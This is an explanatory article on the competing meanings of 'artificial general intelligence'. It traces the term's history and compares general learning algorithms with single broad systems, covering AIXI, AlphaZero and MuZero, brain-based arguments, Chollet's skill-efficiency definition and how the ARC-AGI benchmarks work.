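# What "artificial general intelligence" means: one general learning algorithm or one system with human breadth

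## Where the term came from, and two kinds of generality

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to machine intelligence that can handle many kinds of problems, where an ordinary AI program handles one. Several large AI companies have made it their goal, but researchers disagree on what would count as reaching it. Some use the term for a learning method that would work on almost any task. Others use it for a single program that does many tasks, for a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, or for any collection of machines that could do most paid work. A result that looks like major progress toward one of these can be no progress toward another.

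### A new name for an old goal

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that new technologies, mainly self-replicating molecular factories but also advanced AI, would set off an arms race. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require such a system to be conscious or to resemble a brain, as long as it could replace one in this kind of work.

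The phrase came into general use by another route. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too provocative. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but had no better option, he said in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013). Both names were used for a while. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter written for the book, gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

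Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and DeepMind's *The road to AGI* introduces him as the man who coined the phrase. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after the book. He credits Gubrud with using the term first and himself only with spreading it.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin thought its implied opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted people who had built things like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel concedes that the word is also a problem, since real systems can be more or less general but never totally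 general.

The editors mainly wanted a contrast with what they called narrow AI, a program competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who were frustrated by projects like Deep Blue and thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original aim. In the finished book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) likewise complain that the AI field began with general intelligence as its goal and that most of the field gave it up because it was hard. By then the subject had a bad reputation, as if its advocates were trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that when he helped organize a first workshop in 2006, he found that many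 AI researchers had such ambitions but had kept quiet for fear of their reputations.

So the term began partly as a way to gather people who wanted to work on the old goal, without requiring them to agree on what the goal was. The editors admitted that "general intelligence" was not a fully well-defined term. Their own loose definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. It combines what a system can do now with what it could learn to do, a distinction that is easy to miss. Voss had emphasized only learning, describing general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything".

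Goertzel and Pennachin also rejected the name "human-level intelligence." They argued that human ability is very uneven across tasks, so the phrase is hard to apply to a machine that does not work like a person. Gubrud's definition had used the human brain as its measure, so the question of whether to measure machines against people is about as old as the term.

The word "general" has kept several meanings since. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he last updated in February 2026, sorts them by what a general system is supposed to solve:

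- Every problem there is. Critics like to attack this version, but Wang points out that no AGI researcher has proposed it. He and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".
- Every problem that humans can solve. This is the common reading today, and people who hold it tend to see large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the right path.
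- Every problem that a computer could in principle solve. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no actual machine can run.
- No guaranteed solutions at all, only the ability to attempt any problem that someone can represent to the system. Wang's own project, NARS, belongs here.

### Learning algorithms, trained models and weights

How current AI systems are made helps explain where these readings differ. Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a board position or a sentence, into an output, such as a move or the next word. The calculation contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so the output is useless at first.

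A learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights. The most common kind runs the network on an example, measures how far the output fell short, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. It repeats this, often millions of times. When the developers stop, they have a trained model, which is the same calculation with one particular set of weights. The phase in which the weights change is called training, and in most systems they stay fixed during use.

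A little notation makes the difference plain. Write A for the learning algorithm, D for the data or experience it works from, and w for the weights it produces. Training is then

w = A(D)

and using the trained model on an input x to get an output y is

y = f(x; w).

Both lines contain something that could be "general". A is general if it produces good weights for almost any D that a developer supplies. The trained model is general if one w gives good outputs for many different kinds of input x. Neither kind of generality implies the other, and people who argue about whether a system is general often mean different kinds.

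### One algorithm or one brain

In October 2020 the journalist Will Douglas Heaven distinguished one-algorithm generality from one-brain generality in *MIT Technology Review*. A system has one-algorithm generality if the same learning algorithm can master many tasks, with a separate trained model for each. It has one-brain generality if a single trained model can handle many tasks without being replaced or retrained between them. Heaven called moving from one-algorithm to one-brain generality "one of the biggest open challenges in AI" in a passage reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020).

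Heaven wrote that a one-brain AI would be a better general-purpose AI, or "Legg's multi-tool", but still not a true intelligence. The word "brain" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests something humanlike. A pocket multi-tool conveniently combines pliers and a screwdriver in one handle, but it does only the jobs its maker designed it for. Heaven did think that researchers who want AGI have to build the multi-tool first.

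Fortune (2021) wrote that AGI, if anyone ever built it, would involve "a single piece of software that can handle multiple tasks". Read as a complete definition, this sets a low bar, because a program could meet it by handling just a few tasks. But one paragraph earlier, the same article had described AGI as human-like or even superhuman. Such shifts between definitions are common, both in the press and elsewhere.

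DeepMind soon met the challenge Heaven described, at least in its basic form. Its 2022 system Gato used "the same network with the same weights" to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm (DeepMind, quoted in The Next Web, 2022). Large language models have since made it common for one trained model to do many things, but whether that brought AGI closer depends on what the multi-tool was missing.

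### Three board games

Suppose a laboratory wants a computer to play chess, draughts and Othello, and tries it two ways.

In the first trial the researchers write one learning algorithm, which has a network play against itself and adjusts the weights toward the moves that won. They run it on chess and save the weights. Then they start again from random weights with draughts, and again with Othello. At the end they have three files of weights and three strong players. (AlphaZero, the DeepMind program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), is a real case of this kind, and its successor MuZero extended the approach to video games, as Fortune (2020) reported.)

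This is good evidence that the algorithm is general. The same procedure learned to play three games well, so its success cannot depend on tricks that only work in chess. The evidence is weaker if the researchers retuned the procedure between games, and it is limited even if they didn't, because all three games have fixed rules, a clear winner and an opponent that is always available. A procedure that learns well under those conditions might fail at a task like running a school. The trial also shows no generality in the trained models. The chess network cannot play draughts, and its training did not make draughts quicker to learn, because the researchers discarded the weights between games.

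In the second trial they train one network on all three games and save one file. They have to mix the games during training, because a network that practices them one after another tends to forget how to play the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A visitor can now put any of the three boards in front of the system and get a good move without anyone changing files, so one set of weights can evidently hold all three skills.

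A network that plays three board games well has not necessarily learned anything about board games in general. One test is to compare how much practice it needed with how much separate networks need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh network needs a million practice games to reach a decent standard at any one of the three. If the joint network needs three million to reach that standard at all of them, the skills are stored in one network but may have little else in common. If it needs only 1.5 million, practice at one game has helped with another, which researchers call transfer. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a driver who has memorized particular routes with one who has learned the map. The first may be faster on the routes she knows, but the second can drive everywhere else. The network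 could be like either driver, and its results on those three games alone can't show which.

The second trial also doesn't show whether the system could learn a fourth game. Its weights are now fixed, so the researchers would have to resume training to find out. The trial may even provide less evidence about the algorithm than the first did, if they had to tailor the training to these particular games to make the mixture work.

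### Three properties that come apart

The board games show the difference between a general learning algorithm and a single trained system. Human breadth, meaning competence across the range of cognitive abilities that people have, is a third property, and neither trial comes close to it. The three are easy to confuse because people have all of them, or something close. A person learns chess, cooking and French with one brain, keeps all three skills, and has human breadth by definition. A machine can have some of these properties without the others, as further invented cases show.

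A company could use one excellent learning algorithm to train several hundred models, each for a single customer. One model might find tumors in scans, and another might forecast electricity demand. The algorithm would be very general, but every model the company sold would be narrow AI.

A hypothetical network plays three hundred board games from one set of weights. Its training procedure relies throughout on players taking turns on a grid. The network is one trained system with many skills, but the procedure is useless for anything without a grid, and the network cannot read the rulebook of any game it plays.

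The odd case is a system with human breadth but no general learning algorithm and no single trained model. An example would be a large collection of separate programs, one for each mental ability that psychologists can list, with a dispatcher that sends each request to the right program. Different teams built the programs by different methods, and some use hand-written rules and no learning. Together, the programs cover what people can do on the list. Some readers will feel that this is not really one system, or that it would fail on the first problem that belongs to no program or to several at once. Others will say that if it does everything a person can do, how it is built doesn't matter. Much of the dispute about AGI is between people who have these two reactions.

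The main positions are these:

- Generality belongs to the learning: an AGI is a learner that could master any task, an idea close to Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who set out to measure intelligence for any kind of machine.
- What counts is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, compared with people, and not how many it already has, as François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).
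- Generality belongs to the product of learning: an AGI is one trained system that does many different things.
- An AGI has to match the breadth of human cognition, without large gaps.
- AGI arrives when machines can do people's work, whether one system does it or many do, a view that Gubrud's 1997 definition partly anticipates.
- Generality is the wrong thing to aim for, and the field would do better with another goal.
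- Whatever else it can do, a system that stops learning once its training ends is not yet an AGI.

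## Generality as a learning algorithm that can master any task

Suppose two laboratories each build a machine that can do the same thousand tasks. One wrote a separate program for each task, and the other ran a single learning algorithm a thousand times. The machines are equally capable on those tasks, but to add a new one, the first laboratory has to solve it and write another program, while the second can just run its algorithm again. People who define generality by the ability to learn think the word "general" should refer to this advantage. A list of skills includes only problems that somebody has already solved, while an algorithm that could learn any task would also cover problems nobody thought to list.

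Lists of skills also go out of date. Legg and Hutter point out that people once considered memory and arithmetic hallmarks of human intelligence, but both turned out to be trivial for a computer. Even in chess, computers succeeded largely through brute-force search. If the rules of chess changed, they write, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would capture this ability to adapt.

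### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, then takes an action. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. It then sees the result, and wins the coins if it guessed right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but an agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards, as a rat does in an experiment. Almost any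 game, puzzle or test fits this format.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose behavior a computer program could generate. They may involve chance, as the coin game does.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter only admit environments where this total cannot exceed 1.
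- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Every extra bit of program length halves it.

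There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Even if they could, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner would beat any other on average. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complex polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58. Because the weights favor simple environments, an agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well.

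A toy case with only two environments shows how the sum works.

| | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment, K = 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Complex environment, K = 5 | 1/32 = 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | about 0.119 | about 0.091 |

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.55, but A has the higher universal intelligence. The two environments' programs differ in length by only two bits, yet B would still score lower overall if it earned a perfect 1 in the complex environment and A earned nothing there.

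*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. Any ordinary program for the rules of chess is much longer than that, so chess hardly affects the score, and neither does running a business. Defenders can answer that the measure is meant to detect learning ability, and that an agent able to learn every pattern a 100-bit program can generate would probably do well at chess too. That is plausible, but it relies on an extra assumption about how learning carries over, which is not part of the formula.

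The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter describe a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. It usually picks the action with the best record, but one time in ten it acts at random. This learner outranks both an agent that always acts at random and Deep Blue, which plays superb chess but cannot exploit even trivial patterns in other tasks. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher still, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two buttons brings reward.

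### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

Hutter had described the agent with the highest possible score in 2000, several years before the measure existed. In fact he and Legg derived the measure from it. His agent, AIXI, works like this:

1. Before it has seen anything, it treats every computable environment as a possibility, with simpler ones more probable by the same kind of weighting as above.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Environments that predicted what happened gain, and the others lose.
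3. For each available action, it calculates the total future reward it can expect, averaged over all the environments still in play and assuming that it keeps choosing well afterward.
4. It takes the best action and returns to step 2.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) puts the whole agent into two lines:

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

action = the a that maximizes Q(h, a)

Here ν stands for each possible environment, w(ν) for its starting probability, ξ for the weighted mixture of them all, h for everything that has happened so far, and Q for the expected future reward in that mixture. (The paper also proposes a different universal agent, AIQI, which predicts future reward directly and does not model the environment first.)

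In the coin game, AIXI would start by considering fair coins, biased coins and infinitely many stranger hypotheses. After a long run of heads, it would give most weight to the hypotheses with biased coins and start to guess two heads. It would not need to experiment, because it sees the coins whatever it guesses. Hutter gave AIXI no separate rule for curiosity, but in a game that reveals only the result of the chosen option, it would still try options that look worse as long as the information seemed likely to gain it more reward than it lost by trying them.

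*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". Hutter proved that no agent does better than AIXI on a weighted average across environments. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. For example, a program written for chess will beat AIXI at chess at first.

AIXI's generality lies entirely in its learning algorithm, the A in w = A(D). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that AIXI should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure together, and that a fair comparison with a finished language model requires first giving AIXI the same training data. The language model might still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually as the tests cover more kinds of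 task.

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote that paper, which uses "AGI" to mean a system at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. AIXI is at the far end of the paper's scale, and AGI is a rough region lower on it. So universal intelligence is a measure of how intelligent a machine is, but it sets no threshold at which the machine becomes an AGI.

### Can anyone use the measure?

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones, a limit known as the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this uncomputability as one of the measure's two major limitations. AIXI has the same defect, so no computer can run it.

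Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern of any kind. Nobody can check for every pattern, so in practice they run a batch of statistical tests. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A similar problem arises when AI developers tune their systems to popular benchmarks.

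Legg, Hutter and other researchers have looked for computable versions. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with Levin's Kt complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* proposes using the Speed Prior, which gives most weight to environments that are quick to compute. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a practical version of the score. Any such test can sample only a finite number of environments, so its result is an estimate.

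Some approximations of AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say that the brute-force versions need explosive growth in computing for steady gains. They also suggest that training a huge network to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of the half of AIXI that makes predictions, though planning would have to be added. If so, language models are closer to the universal learner than their origins would suggest. The researchers call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they concede that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

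The other objection seems more damaging to the idea of a single universal scale. A program's length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Hutter answer that the choice hardly matters because any general-purpose language can imitate any other through a translation program, so switching languages changes K by at most the translator's length. But K is in the exponent of each weight, so a translator of only 10 bits could change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy case, if a different language swaps the K values of the two environments, 3 and 5, A's score falls to about 0.053 and B's rises to about 0.128, which makes B the more intelligent agent by this measure.

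AIXI can do very badly if the language is perverse enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting probabilities that makes the agent nearly certain it will never get another reward if it departs from some arbitrary routine. The agent therefore never departs from the routine and never finds out that the belief is false. AIXI's place at the top of the scale is also relative, since according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) it has the maximum score if it and the measure share a reference machine.

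Legg and Hutter have suggested choosing the universal machine by convention, for instance by picking the one with the fewest internal states. This would give everyone the same scale, but it is hard to see why having few states should make a machine's ranking of intelligence the right one. Genewein and colleagues propose collecting as much data as possible from sources people care about and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This is probably the better answer in practice, but it gives up part of the original ambition, because somebody again has to decide which tasks matter.

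### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the best-known real examples of one learning algorithm mastering several tasks. AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move. During training the program plays against itself. After each game, the algorithm adjusts the network to better predict the result and to favor the moves that the search rated highly. As the network's estimates improve, the search finds better moves for the network to imitate.

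The researchers used the same algorithm, network design and almost all the same settings for the three games. The only setting they changed was the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also had to supply each game's rules and a way of laying out its pieces and moves on a grid. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, every training run started from random weights and used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network.

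| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on decades of accumulated expertise in their own games. AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's earlier Go program, in a version that had trained for three days. (Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* gives 13 days for AlphaZero's Go training, presumably for a later and longer run.)

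The AlphaZero algorithm has some of Kasparov's advantage over Deep Blue. If the rules of chess change, it can train a strong player of the new variant within hours, without a grandmaster rewriting anything. A network already trained on ordinary chess is much more like Deep Blue. *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, and describes AlphaZero's achievement as a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games".

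MuZero, from 2019, removed one of the largest pieces of built-in knowledge. AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to determine which moves were legal, what position each move would lead to and when the game was over. MuZero instead learns a model that predicts only what the search needs: the reward, the likely winner or future score, and the best move. The model doesn't have to resemble the actual board. MuZero is still given a list of legal moves for its current position, but within the search it relies on its learned model.

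Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested this on the same three board games and on 57 Atari video games. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On Atari its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of the 57 games. Some settings differed between the board games and Atari. For example, the search ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each game again had its own training run, so the results come from 60 sets of weights.

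MuZero's generality did not extend to every game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get a long series of actions right before scoring, it scored 0 and the human tester 4,753. It also scored 0 in *Pitfall*, and in *Skiing* it did worse than random play. Where it succeeded, it needed 20 billion frames of experience per game, or more than ten years of continuous play, which would count against it on Chollet's measure of efficiency. Google DeepMind says that the two programs show how "a single algorithm" can discover knowledge in a range of settings, and later versions found faster sorting methods and improved the compression of YouTube videos. But all of these settings, like the board games, offer a clear score and easy, unlimited practice, so success in them is little evidence that the approach would work elsewhere.

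### Does the brain run on one learning algorithm?

AIXI cannot run and MuZero only learned games, so the best evidence that one learning algorithm could produce human abilities may be people. In the late 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning, consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. The areas that process sound look much like those that process touch, so perhaps they process different inputs in the same way.

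A current version is the Thousand Brains Theory. According to *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), every cortical column combines what it senses with information about movement to learn models of objects. A column that receives touch from a fingertip could learn the shape of a cup as the finger moves over it, while columns that receive input from the eye learn the same cup by sight. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) describes an AI system based on this theory, with a "learning module" modeled on the column.

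Anatomy gives the idea some support. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, a review of detailed wiring maps, finds that the many similarities between cortical areas strongly favor a repeated circuit, despite some differences. Beul and Hilgetag (2015) are more doubtful in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*. The standard circuit diagram is based on the primary visual cortex, where cells are unusually densely packed and layers unusually distinct. Most other areas have a looser structure, so Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that all areas share the same wiring. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, it is also unsettled how well the diagram applies across species.

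People who believe in a single algorithm often cite experiments on newborn hamsters and ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons damaged one of the places where nerve fibers from the eye normally end and cut the fibers that carry sound to a relay station deep in the brain. Fibers from the eye then grew into the sound relay, which passes signals on to the auditory cortex, and the auditory cortex began to respond to what the animal saw. In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the speaker complains that people retell these experiments sloppily, but grants that they show some interchangeability. Makin and Krakauer (2023) reviewed many of the classic studies of this kind in *Against cortical reorganisation* and doubt that brain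 areas take on new functions after injury or the loss of a sense. This objection hurts the single-algorithm view less than it might seem to, because a shared algorithm would roughly predict that auditory cortex applies its old operation to new input.

The rival view is that the brain is a collection of specialized parts. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer* presents a 14-minute brain scan that finds separate regions for faces, scenes, bodies, written words, speech, language and thinking about other people's minds. Virtually every neurotypical person has these regions. If a different mechanism had to evolve for each function, human breadth would come from many specialized solutions rather than one general learner.

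But specialized regions in an adult brain reflect what it has learned, the counterpart of the weights w, and the dispute is about the learning algorithm A. AlphaZero also ends up with one network that only plays chess and another that only plays Go. The region for written words must owe its specialty largely to learning, because writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a reading device. The regions do turn up in broadly similar places in different people, but the scans can't show whether that is due to innate wiring or just to everyone's eyes and ears connecting to the brain in the same way.

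A shared cortical algorithm seems to be a serious hypothesis, but no more than that. Even if it is right, it covers only the neocortex, and people also depend on structures built quite differently, such as the hippocampus and the cerebellum. An algorithm could also learn everything humans learn without being universal in Legg and Hutter's sense. They note that much of the brain is set up to process information from human sense organs, and they suspect that in arbitrary computable environments a person might not score much higher than some machine learning programs.

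## Generality as learning new skills as efficiently as people do

MuZero needed more than ten years of continuous play to learn each Atari game, while a person can pick up most of those games in an afternoon. Final scores alone don't show this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system gains new skills. On this view, we can tell little about a system's intelligence from its final skill unless we also know how much help and practice it had.

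### Buying skill

Chollet describes two ways for developers to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge about the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or they can supply more practice data. To show how far data alone can go, he imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has met. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar one in storage. The program can barely generalize, but with unlimited practice it could play any video game well, because it would have stored something close to almost every situation the game can produce.

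His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. If an engineer works out how to solve an IQ test and writes the method into a program, the program will pass, but only the engineer has shown intelligence. Chollet therefore wants tests made of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

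### The definition and its parts

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills, and he makes this depend on four things:

- Scope is the set of tasks that count, along with how much value we put on each.
- Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts. Chollet measures them as a fraction of the information in the shortest program that performs the task well enough.
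- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten rounds, further rounds don't count against it. If a slow learner needs a hundred rounds, they all count.
- Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the system still has to work out for itself, beyond what it knew at the start and what would have been enough to do well in practice. It is zero if the simplest program that succeeds in practice also succeeds in the test.

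Each task then contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope, weighted by their value.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and both reach a skill of 0.9. They start with the same knowledge, a fifth of what the shortest good solution contains. The fast learner takes in what practice has to offer the first time. The slow learner has to see the same information six times. With invented numbers, the comparison looks like this:

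| | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.225 |

The two play equally well, but the fast learner is four times as intelligent on this task. Suppose engineers write most of a good strategy into a third program, so that its priors are 0.8. It needs only 0.1 of experience to reach the same skill, but the difficulty also falls to 0.1 because there is little left to work out. Its result is 0.09 / 0.9, or 0.1, the lowest of the three, even though it practiced the least.

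Like universal intelligence, these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. He writes that systems can be compared fairly only if they can learn the same tasks to the same level and start with similar knowledge.

### A human yardstick

Chollet agrees with Legg and Hutter that intelligence is about learning, but rejects their attempt to measure it across all computable environments. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. The human body evolved on the savanna, and a fit person can also swim and climb mountains, but these abilities don't extend to the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialized in a similar way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest. Any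 measure of intelligence therefore has to start by choosing a range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the tasks people can do are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has turned this into a definition of AGI. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses the term for a system that can learn every skill people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can." Unlike universal intelligence, this definition sets a threshold.

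This definition also requires more of a single system. AlphaZero's algorithm trained a separate network for each game, which took hours. When ARC Prize tests a commercial AI model, the same trained model attempts every task with its weights fixed. It has to learn each new task from the input it receives during the session, which researchers call in-context learning. In the notation y = f(x; w), w stays the same while x grows as the model receives more of the task.

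### The grid puzzles

Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, perhaps by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. Every puzzle has a different rule. Solving them requires no prior knowledge beyond what psychologists call Core Knowledge, basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry that children acquire very early.

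People find these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden ones scored 97% and 98%. The best program in a 2020 competition scored about 20%, using brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models then improved at many other tasks but stayed poor at this one until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason step by step before answering.

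ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles need longer chains of reasoning and take a person about 300 seconds each instead of 30. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

The foundation suspects that commercial models scored high on both tests partly because developers had trained them on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process. After millions of such puzzles, even a hidden test contains little that is new to the model. In one check, the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still referred to the colors and matched them to the numbers correctly.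 This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, though it can't show how much of the score came from them.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes between moves, so reflexes don't matter. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

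The designers avoided words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practicing on the public ones should help little.

To find out what people can do, the foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. Half of the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. Ten people tried each game in the test, and a game was included only if at least two of them finished it. This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, though an individual tester could have failed many of them.

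The score depends on how many moves the AI needs. For each level, let h be the median number of moves among the people who completed it and a the number the AI used. The AI's score for the level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

The score is the square of the ratio of human moves to AI moves. If people need 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes programs that try everything until something works. Only moves count, so the AI can take any amount of time to think between them.

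Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level makes up 1/15 of the score and the fifth makes up 5/15. A model that plays as efficiently as people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as people on each one scores 25%. The foundation averages these results over all the games, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

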